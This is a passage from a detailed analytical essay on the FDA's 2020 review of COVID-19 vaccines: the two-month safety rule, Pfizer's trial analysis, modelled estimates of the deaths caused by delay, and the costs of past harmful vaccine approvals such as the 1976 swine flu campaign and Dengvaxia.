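The follow-up rule was meant to catch delayed immune reactions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Catching very rare harms would have required more volunteers rather than longer follow-up. About half of Pfizer's volunteers received the vaccine, so a reaction that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared in the trial.

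Two months was short by the usual standards. Krause and Gruber noted that the World Health Organization had proposed three months for its own emergency listing. Since 2006, the FDA had approved six vaccines that were the first against their diseases, and the main trials of those vaccines had lasted a median of 23 months, according to the *BMJ* article *Covid-19 vaccines*.

The rule was also politically awkward, because it made authorization before the November 3 presidential election very unlikely. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, reported in 2022 that the FDA had sent its draft guidance to the White House in September and that officials there objected to the 60 days of follow-up. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn told the panel he resisted changes because the press would report them and public confidence in the vaccines would fall further.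 On October 6 the agency published the two-month standard in briefing materials without waiting for approval, and the White House cleared the formal guidance later that day.

In 2020 the president wanted a quick approval, and FDA officials feared that people would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed. These pressures differed from the one Alexander Schmidt described in the 1970s, when politicians punished the FDA only for approvals.

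The rule delayed Pfizer by about a week after the company announced its results on November 9. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said on November 17 that the trial had reached the two-month mark, as TV Azteca's *Resultados de vacuna Covid-19 no están relacionadas con elecciones de EUA* reported. The company applied three days later. But the rule may have caused a longer delay, because it also removed Pfizer's main reason to look at its results early.

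### Why Pfizer waited for 94 cases

Pfizer originally planned to first analyze its trial results when 32 volunteers had fallen ill. Drug Discovery and Development reported that the result would count as a success if at least 26 of them had received the placebo. With equal groups, a split of 26 to 6 means the vaccine prevented about 77 percent of cases. With so few cases, though, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 43 to 92 percent by a standard calculation.

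Bourla had suggested that results would come in October, but late that month the companies decided they wanted to drop the analysis planned at 32 cases. While they discussed this with the FDA, their laboratory stopped confirming new cases and stored the samples. When they announced the results, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) said they had agreed to wait for at least 62 cases, and that the count had reached 94 by the time the discussions ended.

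In hindsight, 32 cases would probably have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. It prevented about 95 percent of cases, so only one or two of the 32 would likely have been in the vaccinated group. But an analysis at that point would have provided less information about severe disease, and it would not have lengthened the safety follow-up.

Donald Trump accused Pfizer of holding back news of its vaccine results until after the 2020 election. In 2025, the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee investigated remarks by Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine scientist. GSK, which later employed him, told the committee that he had described a decision, involving Pfizer's three most senior research executives, to deliberately slow clinical testing until after the election. According to GSK, he said they had delayed the results before they had to disclose them, rather than hiding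 finished results.

Dormitzer disputes that account. He told Fierce Pharma that he and his colleagues did "everything we could" to reach the FDA as early as possible (*House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data*). Bourla has said that he learned the results only on November 8. In June 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed Dormitzer, noting that his lawyer had not disputed GSK's main assertions. The committee's letter establishes little more than an allegation, because it cites no internal Pfizer record of a decision to slow the trial.

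The stored samples are consistent with either explanation. A company could have stopped testing to avoid getting results before the election, or because it was renegotiating its trial plan with the regulator. Emails from late October about who ordered the pause, and why, would be much better evidence than a conversation someone else recalled four years later.

Even a deliberate pause would have mattered less to patients than the political dispute suggests. Under the two-month rule, Pfizer couldn't have applied until about the middle of November, whatever it knew in October. A pause would have changed what voters heard before the election, but it would have delayed the application by a few days at most. The delay would have been longer only if the FDA had been willing to accept an application with less safety data.

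### Three weeks of review

The FDA took 21 days to authorize Pfizer's vaccine after the company applied. Reason's *The Pandemic Could Have Been Over Much Sooner* argues that the agency could have studied the data as they came in and been ready to decide the day Pfizer applied. The Dispatch's *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die*, written by a Johns Hopkins scientist during the review, similarly criticized the wait for the advisory meeting. More than 2,000 Americans were dying each day at the time.

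British regulators reviewed the data during the trial, an approach called rolling review. Adams reports in *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine prevents 90% of infections, interim trial analysis finds* that their accelerated review was already under way when Pfizer announced its results. They authorized the vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA did. The first British patient outside a trial received it on December 8, six days before the first American.

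So the British example supports a saving of roughly a week, rather than the three weeks that Reason's proposal would have saved. Even with rolling review, Britain decided 12 days after Pfizer applied in the United States. A regulator may have been able to move faster, but this case has no example of it.

A quicker review would have left less unknown than any other shortcut, because the FDA would have had the same trial results. It would mainly have had less time to check the company's analysis and to let outside advisers question it in public. If the FDA had held the same meeting a week earlier, it probably would have lost no important knowledge.

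Politics may have affected the final hours too. On December 11, after the advisers had met, Trump publicly demanded that Hahn release the vaccines. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the White House chief of staff also called him and made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job. The FDA authorized the vaccine that day.

### Scarce doses and nursing homes

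The journalist Brendan Borrell, who wrote *The First Shots*, a book on the vaccine race, replied to the critics in *The Atlantic*. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* quotes part of his article, including a claim by the economist Garett Jones that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would likely have saved at least 100,000 American lives. Borrell thought this figure was based on a delay of six to eight weeks, without which vaccination would have begun by the end of October.

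He found that timeline unrealistic. In a passage that Hot Air reprinted, he wrote that the FDA was judging a new technology against a new disease, and that it was hard to imagine cutting more than a week from the review. He estimated that the two-month rule caused a delay of two to three weeks at most, because without it Pfizer might have applied before the election and vaccination might have begun in the third week of November. His dates imply a slightly longer delay, since the third week of November was three to four weeks before December 14.

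Borrell also doubted that many doses would have been ready. In September, Bourla had predicted hundreds of thousands of doses in October and a few million in November, but production grew more slowly than he expected. An earlier authorization would have let people use the finished doses sooner, but it wouldn't have increased the supply.

Officials also lacked clear information about the vaccine supply. The government expected Pfizer to provide more than two-thirds of the vaccines due in late 2020, but its contract with the company required only limited reporting of delays, according to NPR (2021). A deputy to the health secretary accused Pfizer of concealing the shortfall, which the company denied.

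The scarcity of doses weakens the largest claims about delay, but even a small supply could have prevented many deaths if it had arrived a few weeks earlier. As Borrell acknowledged, the first doses could have gone to the 1.4 million elderly residents of nursing homes, about 5,000 of whom were dying of COVID-19 each week in early December.

Some officials considered a way to vaccinate nursing home residents before authorization. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine center, told Borrell that Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, had asked Hahn and Anthony Fauci to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply for a compassionate use program. The program, which never went ahead, would have let doctors prescribe the vaccines to residents while the trials continued.

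If nursing home vaccination had begun as soon as Pfizer had its results, residents could have received their first doses up to five weeks earlier. Doctors would have known by then that the vaccine prevented illness in the trial, but less about how well it worked in very frail people. Safety would also have been hard to judge. Many nursing home residents die of other causes in any month, so some would have died soon after vaccination by coincidence. Without a comparison group, doctors could not easily have told those deaths from any that the vaccine caused.

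Starting before November 9 would have saved more time, but residents would have received the vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. A resident facing a deadly winter outbreak might still have accepted that risk. Early access is a form of staged release, and its value depends heavily on who gets the vaccine first.

### Starting the trials earlier

The companies could have saved the most time in the months before July 27. If they had begun large safety trials around May, they could have given both doses and completed two months of follow-up by late August, nearly three months before Pfizer applied. This would have satisfied the FDA's safety rule.

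Starting the large trials earlier would have meant knowing less from the small ones. Pfizer and BioNTech were still comparing candidates and did not announce their final choice until late July. An earlier start could have exposed tens of thousands of volunteers to a worse version or a poorly chosen dose, or required the companies to run several large trials at once and abandon most of them. Given how many people were dying, paying for some wasted trials might have been sensible, but whether the risk to volunteers was acceptable is a separate question.

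Researchers could tell whether the vaccine worked only after enough volunteers had caught the virus, and more safety data would not have changed that. Doubling the size of a trial roughly doubles the rate at which cases accumulate, so a larger trial can give an answer sooner, but only if the virus is spreading enough where the volunteers live.

Human challenge trials avoid that wait by giving some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, deliberately exposing them all to the virus, and comparing the results. Two doses, two weeks for immunity to develop and two weeks of observation would take about eight weeks, compared with 15 weeks for the first results from Pfizer's trial. Reason cites an estimate that challenge trials in the summer of 2020 could have made vaccines available to the public as early as September.

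That date assumes nearly everything would have gone well. Researchers would first have had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infected people without making them dangerously ill. British regulators, whom Reason praises for allowing challenge trials, did not approve one until February 2021.

Volunteers for challenge trials would also have been young and healthy, to reduce their risk, so the results would have provided little direct evidence of protection for the elderly people who were most likely to die. A challenge trial could have replaced the wait for infections, but it is too small to detect uncommon side effects. The FDA would still have needed a large safety trial, which would have had to start earlier too.

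Even if both trials had succeeded by September, very little vaccine would have been available. Bourla expected only hundreds of thousands of doses in October, and production fell behind his forecast. Vaccinating most older Americans before the winter would have required more manufacturing capacity in the spring, when nobody knew which vaccine would work.

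## How many deaths would earlier COVID-19 vaccination have prevented?

If vaccination had started a month earlier, tens of thousands fewer Americans would probably have died. The most detailed study estimates about 53,000 fewer deaths by July 2021, and about 133,000 fewer for a start three months earlier. The FDA's review of Pfizer's vaccine took only three weeks, so a faster review would have prevented fewer deaths, perhaps 6,000 to 12,000 if the agency had saved one week and 17,000 to 37,000 if it had decided on the day Pfizer applied. All these figures are for a vaccine that turned out to work and to be safe enough, and they don't subtract any harm that might have come from approving one on weaker evidence.

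### Multiplying deaths by days

The simplest method multiplies daily deaths by days of delay. In December 2020, Marginal Revolution's *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* estimated how many people would die if the FDA postponed its December 10 meeting on Pfizer's vaccine by a month. COVID-19 was killing about 2,600 Americans a day, but the post used 2,000 for simplicity and multiplied by 30 days to get 60,000 deaths. It described this as a starting point and listed complications such as the season and the supply of freezers.

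An invented example shows when this method works. Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a day, a vaccine prevents every death, and vaccinating everyone at a steady pace takes 100 days. A campaign that starts 30 days earlier saves only 9,000 people during those 30 days, because on average 15 percent of the population is vaccinated. But it stays ahead of the later campaign for another 100 days. By the time both have finished, the earlier one has saved 60,000 more people, which is the number the simple method gives.

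Most of those 60,000 people would have died after the 30 days, so the result depends on whether the disease is still killing 2,000 people a day by then. If the wave ends after 60 days, the earlier start saves only 27,000 lives. If people also need two weeks to become immune, it saves about 18,600. Real campaigns start with the people most likely to die, so more of the benefit comes early.

COVID-19 deaths in the United States fell sharply during the vaccination campaign. Figures in *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) imply about 200,000 deaths in the first three months of 2021 and about 46,000 in the next three. Half the doses that Americans received by July were given in that second period. Vaccination was one reason for the fall, but giving those later doses a month sooner would have prevented fewer deaths than the December death rate suggests.

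The simple method can also underestimate the deaths prevented. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect others, so vaccinating them just before a wave can stop infections that would have led to many more. *Evaluating the COVID-19 vaccination program in Japan* gives an extreme example, estimating that a campaign 14 days earlier would have cut infections by 54 percent and that a later one would have raised them by 117 percent.

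Protection also fades without a booster. Someone vaccinated in November has less protection the following winter than someone vaccinated in December, so an earlier start can cause some deaths later on. *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* accounted for this in modeling a scenario where everyone over 50 in New South Wales had completed vaccination by July 28, 2021. It estimated 440 fewer deaths out of 3,495, with a plausible range of 10 to 890.

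### Running the epidemic again

To account for all these effects at once, researchers need a model of how the virus spread. Więcek and colleagues built one for the United States and Britain. All five authors worked at 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that promotes human challenge trials, and they released the study as a preprint, before peer review.

The model sorts the population by age and by stage of infection. People start out susceptible, become exposed and then infected, and either recover or die. The more infected people there are, the faster others catch the virus. Vaccination lowers the chance of infection and of severe illness, but its protection wears off. Immunity gained from infection also wears off, after 250 days on average.

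The researchers were unsure how well the vaccines worked and how long protection lasted, so they drew 100 sets of plausible values. For each set, they adjusted the spread of the virus over time until the model roughly reproduced the deaths each country reported through the end of 2021. Then they reran the model with vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier and everything else unchanged. The table gives the average number of deaths prevented.

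| Country and end of count | 30 days earlier | 60 days earlier | 90 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, to April 2021 | 35,000 | 88,000 | 107,000 |
| US, to July 2021 | 53,000 | 116,000 | 133,000 |
| US, to January 2022 | 45,000 | 121,000 | 175,000 |
| UK, to April 2021 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| UK, to July 2021 | 10,000 | 31,000 | 48,000 |
| UK, to January 2022 | 8,000 | 41,000 | 65,000 |

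The main estimates run to July 2021. Starting vaccination 90 days earlier rather than 30 multiplies the benefit almost fivefold in Britain and by two and a half in the United States. British deaths rose very steeply at the start of 2021, and a 90-day head start would have protected many people before that peak, compared with few for a 30-day head start.

The American figures for January 2022 are much less certain than those for July 2021. If vaccination had started 30 days earlier, 95 percent of the model's runs fall between 3,000 and 102,000 deaths prevented. If it had started 60 days earlier, the same share fall between 32,000 extra deaths and 222,000 deaths prevented. The extra deaths occur in runs where protection fades before the next winter wave. The study's text gives the American range to January 2022 as 45,000 to 65,000, but its table gives 45,000 to 175,000. The table is probably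 right, since 65,000 is the British figure for 90 days.

Other choices lower the estimates:

- When the authors fitted the model to excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal number) instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, the American range to July 2021 fell from 53,000–133,000 to 44,000–120,000. The British figures fell by about a third.
- If 10 percent fewer people had wanted an early vaccine, the American range would have been 40,000 to 120,000. If that reluctance had lasted beyond the summer, the benefit would have been much smaller.
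- Changing the assumed efficacy of the vaccine, or the duration of immunity, usually reduced the benefit, sometimes by a third or a half.

The model also keeps people's behavior as it was. If an earlier vaccine had brought deaths down sooner, many people would have gone back to restaurants and offices sooner, and some of them would have caught the virus. This would have reduced the number of lives saved, although ending restrictions earlier would also have been a benefit.

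The most important omission is the health risk of approving a less safe or less effective vaccine, which Więcek and colleagues deliberately left out because they wanted to measure only the potential benefit of speed. Their 30-day figure works out to nearly 1,800 American deaths for each day of delay, but this assumes the vaccine is safe and effective, which regulators didn't yet know in the fall of 2020.

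### Would there have been enough doses?

The estimates for 60 and 90 days depend on a generous assumption about supply. The study assumes that Pfizer and Moderna made 70 million doses in 2020, with output rising from March to July and then holding steady until two weeks before authorization. The companies would therefore have had large stocks by the fall, but Pfizer missed its production forecasts, which suggests that it did not.

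In both the 60-day and 90-day scenarios, Americans receive about 56 million doses by January 1, 2021, compared with the 4.5 million they actually received. That 56 million is four-fifths of the doses the study assumes the two companies made that year. In the 30-day scenario, Americans receive 24 million by then, which is easier to believe. Officials planned to start releasing 6.4 million Pfizer doses within a day of authorization, and 12.5 million Moderna doses on a similar schedule, according to a news report quoted by the blog Maximum Progress.

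The American and British scenarios also use some of the same doses. With a start 90 days earlier, the two countries together use about 86 million doses by January 1, more than the 70 million the study assumes existed. AstraZeneca's vaccine might have covered part of Britain's share, but the study's supply estimate excludes it. The combined figure of up to 180,000 lives saved in the two countries is therefore probably too high.

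On the other hand, companies decided how fast to expand production partly by guessing when regulators would approve their vaccines. If they had expected approval in September, they might have built capacity sooner. The estimates don't account for this possibility, so they could be too low.

They also assumed that the first country to approve a vaccine would get deliveries first. Some of those doses would otherwise have gone to people in other countries. Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2023), in *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality*, estimated that sharing vaccines among countries in proportion to population would have saved about 670,000 more lives. Additional deaths elsewhere could therefore have offset some of the American lives saved by an earlier start.

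Even a much smaller benefit could justify spending money on speed. Więcek and colleagues considered a $100 million program with a 6 percent chance of bringing approval forward by 30 days, a 3 percent chance of 60 days and a 1 percent chance of 90 days. They assumed the vaccine had a one-in-three chance of succeeding. On average, the program would save 3,300 lives in the two countries. The study gives the cost as about $300 per life, but $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000. That is still far less than the $4.5 million to $10 million at which Gupta, Cantor and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths*, valued each American life saved by vaccination.

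### Other estimates

Several other writers have estimated the toll of the delay. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, published its figures in December 2020. Maximum Progress posted two models on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Covid in the Nursing Homes* (Bjoerkheim and Tabarrok, 2022) covers only nursing home residents. CIDRAP's *US delays, mixed messages in COVID booster rollout* describes a Northwestern-led study of the later decision on booster doses.

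| Estimate | How much earlier | US deaths prevented | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIER | 30, 160 or 240 days | 30,000, 160,000 or 240,000 | Average daily deaths times days |
| Marginal Revolution | 30 days | 60,000 | 2,000 deaths a day times days |
| Garett Jones | "A few weeks" | At least 100,000 | None given in the quoted passage |
| Maximum Progress, linear | Three weeks or four months | 17,000 or 130,000 | Scales down actual deaths as more people have two doses |
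| Maximum Progress, epidemic model | Three weeks or four months | 112,000 or 350,000 | Vaccination also slows the spread |
| Bjoerkheim and Tabarrok | Five or ten weeks | 14,000 or 40,000 | Nursing home residents only |
| Więcek and colleagues | 30, 60 or 90 days | 53,000, 116,000 or 133,000 | Epidemic model, counted to July 2021 |
| Booster study | About two months, with Israel's uptake | 29,000 | Vaccine effectiveness in one county, applied nationally |

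AIER divided the 297,000 American deaths up to mid-December 2020 by the 280 days of the pandemic to get about 1,000 a day. That average is too low for a delay in November and December, when more than twice as many people died each day. AIER's highest figure is too high. For that figure, AIER assumed that Moderna would have started selling its vaccine on April 1, before anyone knew whether it worked, and that the pandemic would have ended 240 days sooner. This would have prevented about four-fifths of the deaths up to mid-December, but AIER itself expected sales to start slowly and supplies to be limited.

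Jones's figure is close to the 60-day estimate by Więcek and colleagues, but that estimate assumes tens of millions of doses that probably wouldn't have existed. Borrell, quoted by Marginal Revolution, wrote that the precise human toll of the delay "remains a mystery".

The estimates from Maximum Progress's two models differ more than sixfold for the same three weeks. The linear model takes the actual deaths each week and reduces them according to how many more people would have had two doses. It leaves out any effect on the spread of the virus, so the blog calls its estimate a lower bound. The estimate is also low because the model treats the vaccinated as a cross-section of the population, although older people were vaccinated first, and because it counts no benefit from a single dose.

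The blog's epidemic model, adapted from one by the economist Andrew Atkeson, accounts for the spread of the virus and people's tendency to take more care when deaths rise. But it immediately groups vaccinated people with those who have recovered, which probably exaggerates how well the vaccines stopped transmission. The blog also describes shifting the start date in 28-day steps, so the 112,000 figure seems to cover four weeks, not three. Even over four weeks, that is 4,000 lives saved for each day gained, well above the number of Americans dying of COVID-19 each day when the FDA was reviewing Pfizer's vaccine. This is possible if early vaccination stops long chains of infection, but it's about twice the rate that Więcek and colleagues found.

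The nursing home estimate needs the fewest assumptions about supply, because two doses for every elderly resident would have taken fewer than 3 million doses. The estimated 14,000 deaths prevented by starting five weeks earlier are a little more than half of the 25,000 deaths that would occur in five weeks at the early December rate of 5,000 a week. Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Birx Plan for Early Vaccination of the Nursing Homes* (2022) that compassionate use could have allowed this earlier start without finishing the trials any sooner. Więcek and colleagues describe the estimate of 40,000 deaths prevented as the benefit of starting three months earlier, but the paper's abstract gives ten weeks.

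Israel began giving boosters to people over 60 on July 29, 2021, and the United States followed about two months later, at first only for older and high-risk people. The booster study used death and vaccination records from Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, to estimate how well vaccines prevented death in people aged 55 and over, then applied the result to the whole country. It estimated that matching Israel's rollout would have prevented 29,418 of the 56,566 deaths among vaccinated people who were eligible for a booster. The American campaign, despite its slower start, prevented about 42,000 deaths.

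Only part of those 29,418 deaths can be attributed to late authorization, because the study assumes the United States would have matched Israel's speed and uptake as well as its starting date. FDA scientists' doubts about whether boosters were necessary may have discouraged some people from getting them, but many Americans would have skipped a booster whatever the agency did.

Estimates from Brazil also combine the start date and pace of vaccination. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimated that starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating a quarter faster in Rio de Janeiro would have prevented about 31,700 deaths, or 45 percent of the total after vaccination began. Nationally, *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimated that vaccination saved 58,000 people over 60 in its first seven months and would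 have saved another 47,000 if the government had started earlier.

### What if the vaccines saved fewer people overall?

An estimate of how many deaths earlier vaccination would have prevented depends on how many deaths vaccination did prevent, and researchers disagree widely about that number. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) fitted an epidemic model to reported deaths in 185 countries and territories and then ran it without vaccines. It estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million when the model was fitted to excess deaths instead. According to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*, the vaccine directly protected 15.5 million of those 19.8 million people. The rest benefited from less transmission and less crowded hospitals.

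Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, estimated a far lower number for a longer period, with 2.5 million deaths prevented by October 2024 (range 1.4 to 4 million). They criticized earlier studies for relying on strong modeling assumptions without accounting for the uncertainty. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis dismisses the earliest estimates as "based on 2021 speculations".

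Agrawal and colleagues instead compared death rates as vaccines arrived in different countries at different times. They estimated that the vaccination campaign prevented 2.4 million excess deaths in 141 countries. This total is much closer to Ioannidis's than to Watson's, although it covers fewer countries than Watson's and may cover different months.

The dispute matters here because Więcek and colleagues used a slightly modified version of Watson's model. In their version, 762,000 Americans die by December 2021 with vaccines and 2.5 million die without them. If the model greatly overstates how many deaths vaccines prevented, it probably also overstates how many more earlier vaccination would have prevented.

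Watson's first total is about six times Ioannidis's, but that doesn't justify dividing the delay estimates by six. Most of Watson's 14.4 million deaths belong to waves that never happened, in an imagined world where the virus spread for a year without vaccines, and nobody can observe how people and governments would have behaved there. Estimating the effect of a one-month delay requires less speculation. Americans died in large numbers in the winter of 2020–21, most of them before they could have received two doses, and the question is how many of those deaths a slightly earlier campaign would have prevented.

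Estimates for the United States in those months disagree less. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* estimated that vaccination prevented 118,000 deaths in the first six months. Gupta and colleagues compared states that vaccinated at different rates and estimated 139,000 by May 9, 2021. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* estimated 241,000 by the end of June, and calculated that vaccinating at half the actual pace would have led to 77,000 more deaths. The highest figure is about twice the lowest. If the estimates of delay are wrong by a similar factor, the 30-day figure of 53,000 could be closer to 27,000, which is still large.

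Some of Ioannidis's findings strengthen the case for speed. HealthDay (2025) reports that 82 percent of the deaths prevented were among people vaccinated before their first infection. Each month of delay let more people catch the virus before vaccination, which reduced the vaccine's benefit to them. Most of the benefit also went to older people, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, and many of them were among the first eligible. So even if the whole campaign prevented relatively few deaths, the first few weeks of delay could still have caused many.

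### The deaths due to regulatory review

Nobody has modeled the FDA's three-week review as carefully as a 30-day delay, so the best available approach is to scale down the existing estimates. In the model by Więcek and colleagues, starting vaccination 60 days earlier saves about twice as many Americans as starting 30 days earlier, so it's reasonable to assume that lives saved are roughly proportional to time for shorter periods too. The table below covers one week, the period Britain's example supports, and the full three weeks of the review.

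| Basis for the estimate | One week earlier | Three weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Progress, linear model | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Więcek and colleagues, to April 2021 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Więcek and colleagues, to July 2021 | 12,000 | 37,000 |
| Maximum Progress, epidemic model | 28,000 | 84,000 |

The estimate in the last row is doubtful because its model probably overestimates how much the vaccines reduced transmission. Based on the other rows, shortening the review by one week would have prevented about 6,000 to 12,000 American deaths, and shortening it by three weeks would have prevented about 17,000 to 37,000. The true number could be lower if fewer doses were ready in early December than a week or two later, or if earlier vaccination would have led to more deaths the next winter.

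The nursing home study suggests that the number was well above zero. Its figure of 14,000 deaths over five weeks averages 2,800 a week among residents alone, and the 6.4 million doses that officials planned to release first would have been more than enough for every resident.

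## What does approving a harmful countermeasure cost?

Some of the best-known vaccine scares involved few direct injuries. The 1976 swine flu vaccine probably caused about 450 cases of a paralyzing illness among 45 million recipients. By the end of the 2021 pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, US officials had confirmed 15 cases of a dangerous clotting disorder after nearly 8 million doses. These numbers are small next to the thousands of deaths that a few weeks of delay can cause, but in both cases the side effect was rare and appeared soon after vaccination. A common side effect that took a year to appear could injure hundreds of thousands of people before anyone noticed. A bad approval can also do harm without directly injuring anyone, if people rely on a product that doesn't work or stop trusting products that do.

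### Injuries, false security and spoiled trials

Direct injury is the easiest harm to calculate. The number of people injured is the number who receive the product multiplied by the rate of injury. If 10 million people receive a vaccine that seriously injures one in 100,000, it will seriously injure 100 people. If a fifth of them die, it will kill 20.

A useless product can lead to deaths even if it has no side effects. Suppose 10 million elderly people are avoiding crowds during an epidemic, and 10,000 of them (one in 1,000) will still die of the disease that winter. They then receive a vaccine that regulators wrongly believe is effective. If a quarter of them return to normal life and double their risk, another 2,500 die, and some of them infect other people first. The size of this effect depends on how much people change their behavior, which is hard to predict.

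Approval also makes it harder to discover that the approval was a mistake. Volunteers who received a placebo in the trial will usually want the real vaccine, and once they get it, researchers lose the comparison they need to detect side effects that take a long time to appear. Later vaccines may then have to be tested against the first one instead of a placebo. If the first vaccine prevents 90 percent of cases, its recipients fall ill at a tenth of the placebo rate, so researchers need about ten times as many volunteers to see the same number of cases in that group. A useless first vaccine would interfere less with later trials, because it would act as a placebo, but it would still use up money and factory space.

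Finally, people who feel that officials misled them may refuse other vaccines. A product that injured a few hundred people could then lead to many more deaths from unrelated diseases. This cost is the hardest to measure, and most of the evidence on it comes from Dengvaxia and the pauses of 2021.

### Why time to detection matters

The number of people a harmful vaccine injures depends heavily on how many receive it before officials withdraw it. The number vaccinated by then is roughly the daily pace of vaccination multiplied by the days it takes for the harm to appear and for officials to confirm it. At a million people a day, if a side effect appears after a week and takes another month to confirm, about 37 million people will have had the vaccine. If the side effect takes a year to appear, nearly every willing person in the United States will have had it.

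The table uses invented numbers to show how the rate of harm and the time to detection combine.

| Rate of serious harm | When it appears | People vaccinated before discovery | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Within weeks | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Within weeks | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | After a year | 250 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | After a year | 250 million | 250,000 |

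A large trial would probably catch a common harm that appears within weeks, though it could miss a very rare one. But enrolling more people doesn't help a trial detect latent harm, which appears only after the period that trials observe. Stopping the vaccination campaign once the harm appears doesn't help much either, because by then everyone has had the vaccine. Latent harm is even harder to recognize if it resembles a common condition, such as a heart attack.

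The example at the beginning assumed that a harmful vaccine would kill 20,000 people before doctors recognized the problem. This could happen if 200 million people received a vaccine that killed one in 10,000. None of the vaccines below is known to have been nearly that deadly.

### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976 US officials launched a swine flu vaccination campaign because they feared a pandemic. Doctors then found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among the recipients. The disorder can occur without vaccination, so investigators had to work out whether there were more cases than usual or whether doctors were looking harder. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, leading epidemiologists debated this, but the consensus was that there appeared to be an excess.

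*Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases among the 45 million recipients. *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination* reports that about 4 percent of people with the syndrome die within a year and 10 to 20 percent are permanently disabled. At those rates, the vaccine caused about 18 deaths and 45 to 90 permanent disabilities.

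Henry Miller, the former FDA physician, gives higher figures, 532 cases and 32 deaths, which NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* repeats. Some of those 532 people would probably have developed the syndrome without the vaccine. It typically affects one or two people per 100,000 each year, so 45 million people would have 75 to 150 cases in any two months, enough to explain the difference. By either count, the vaccine killed fewer than one in a million recipients.

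The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is remembered as a failure largely because the pandemic never came. By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and there was no sign that the virus was spreading. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* argues that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

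Judging the decision only by its outcome would therefore be unfair. Suppose the vaccine would have prevented 100,000 American deaths in a pandemic. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only one in 1,000, vaccination would have prevented 100 deaths on average, which is more than the 32 deaths Miller counts. However, this compares vaccinating at once with never vaccinating. Officials could also have stored the doses until the virus began to spread, which would have avoided the injuries but delayed vaccination if a pandemic had come.

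### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, to schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. A likely explanation is that the vaccine acts like a first infection, and second dengue infections are often worse. The government suspended the program, but over 830,000 children had already received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

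An estimated 80 to 85 percent of the children in the program had already had dengue, and Dengvaxia gave them partial protection. The other 15 to 20 percent, or about 125,000 to 166,000 of the vaccinated children, faced a higher risk of severe illness if they caught the disease.

Doctors could not easily tell which children the vaccine had harmed, because its protection was only partial and some children who had already had dengue would fall seriously ill again despite vaccination. The public and the media still widely blamed the vaccine for severe dengue and deaths among vaccinated children, while nobody could identify the children it had kept out of the hospital. Critics of the FDA complain about this imbalance.

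The scare also affected other vaccines. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* estimates that 86 to 89 percent of people in the three highest-ranking countries that year strongly agreed that vaccines were safe, compared with about 9 percent in France and Japan. After Sanofi's announcement, general vaccination rates in the Philippines fell sharply, which helped measles and polio spread. Confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020.

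Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini held group discussions with 41 people in Quezon City two months after the announcement (*Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, 2018). Parents regretted the vaccination and had lost trust in public institutions. The study was too small to show how common these feelings were.

False news reports and political fights over the scare added to the damage from the vaccine's flaw. According to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, a shortage of health workers had also already hindered vaccination in the country. The number of measles cases caused by the scare is therefore hard to estimate, but those cases may have harmed more children than Dengvaxia did.

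### The pauses of 2021

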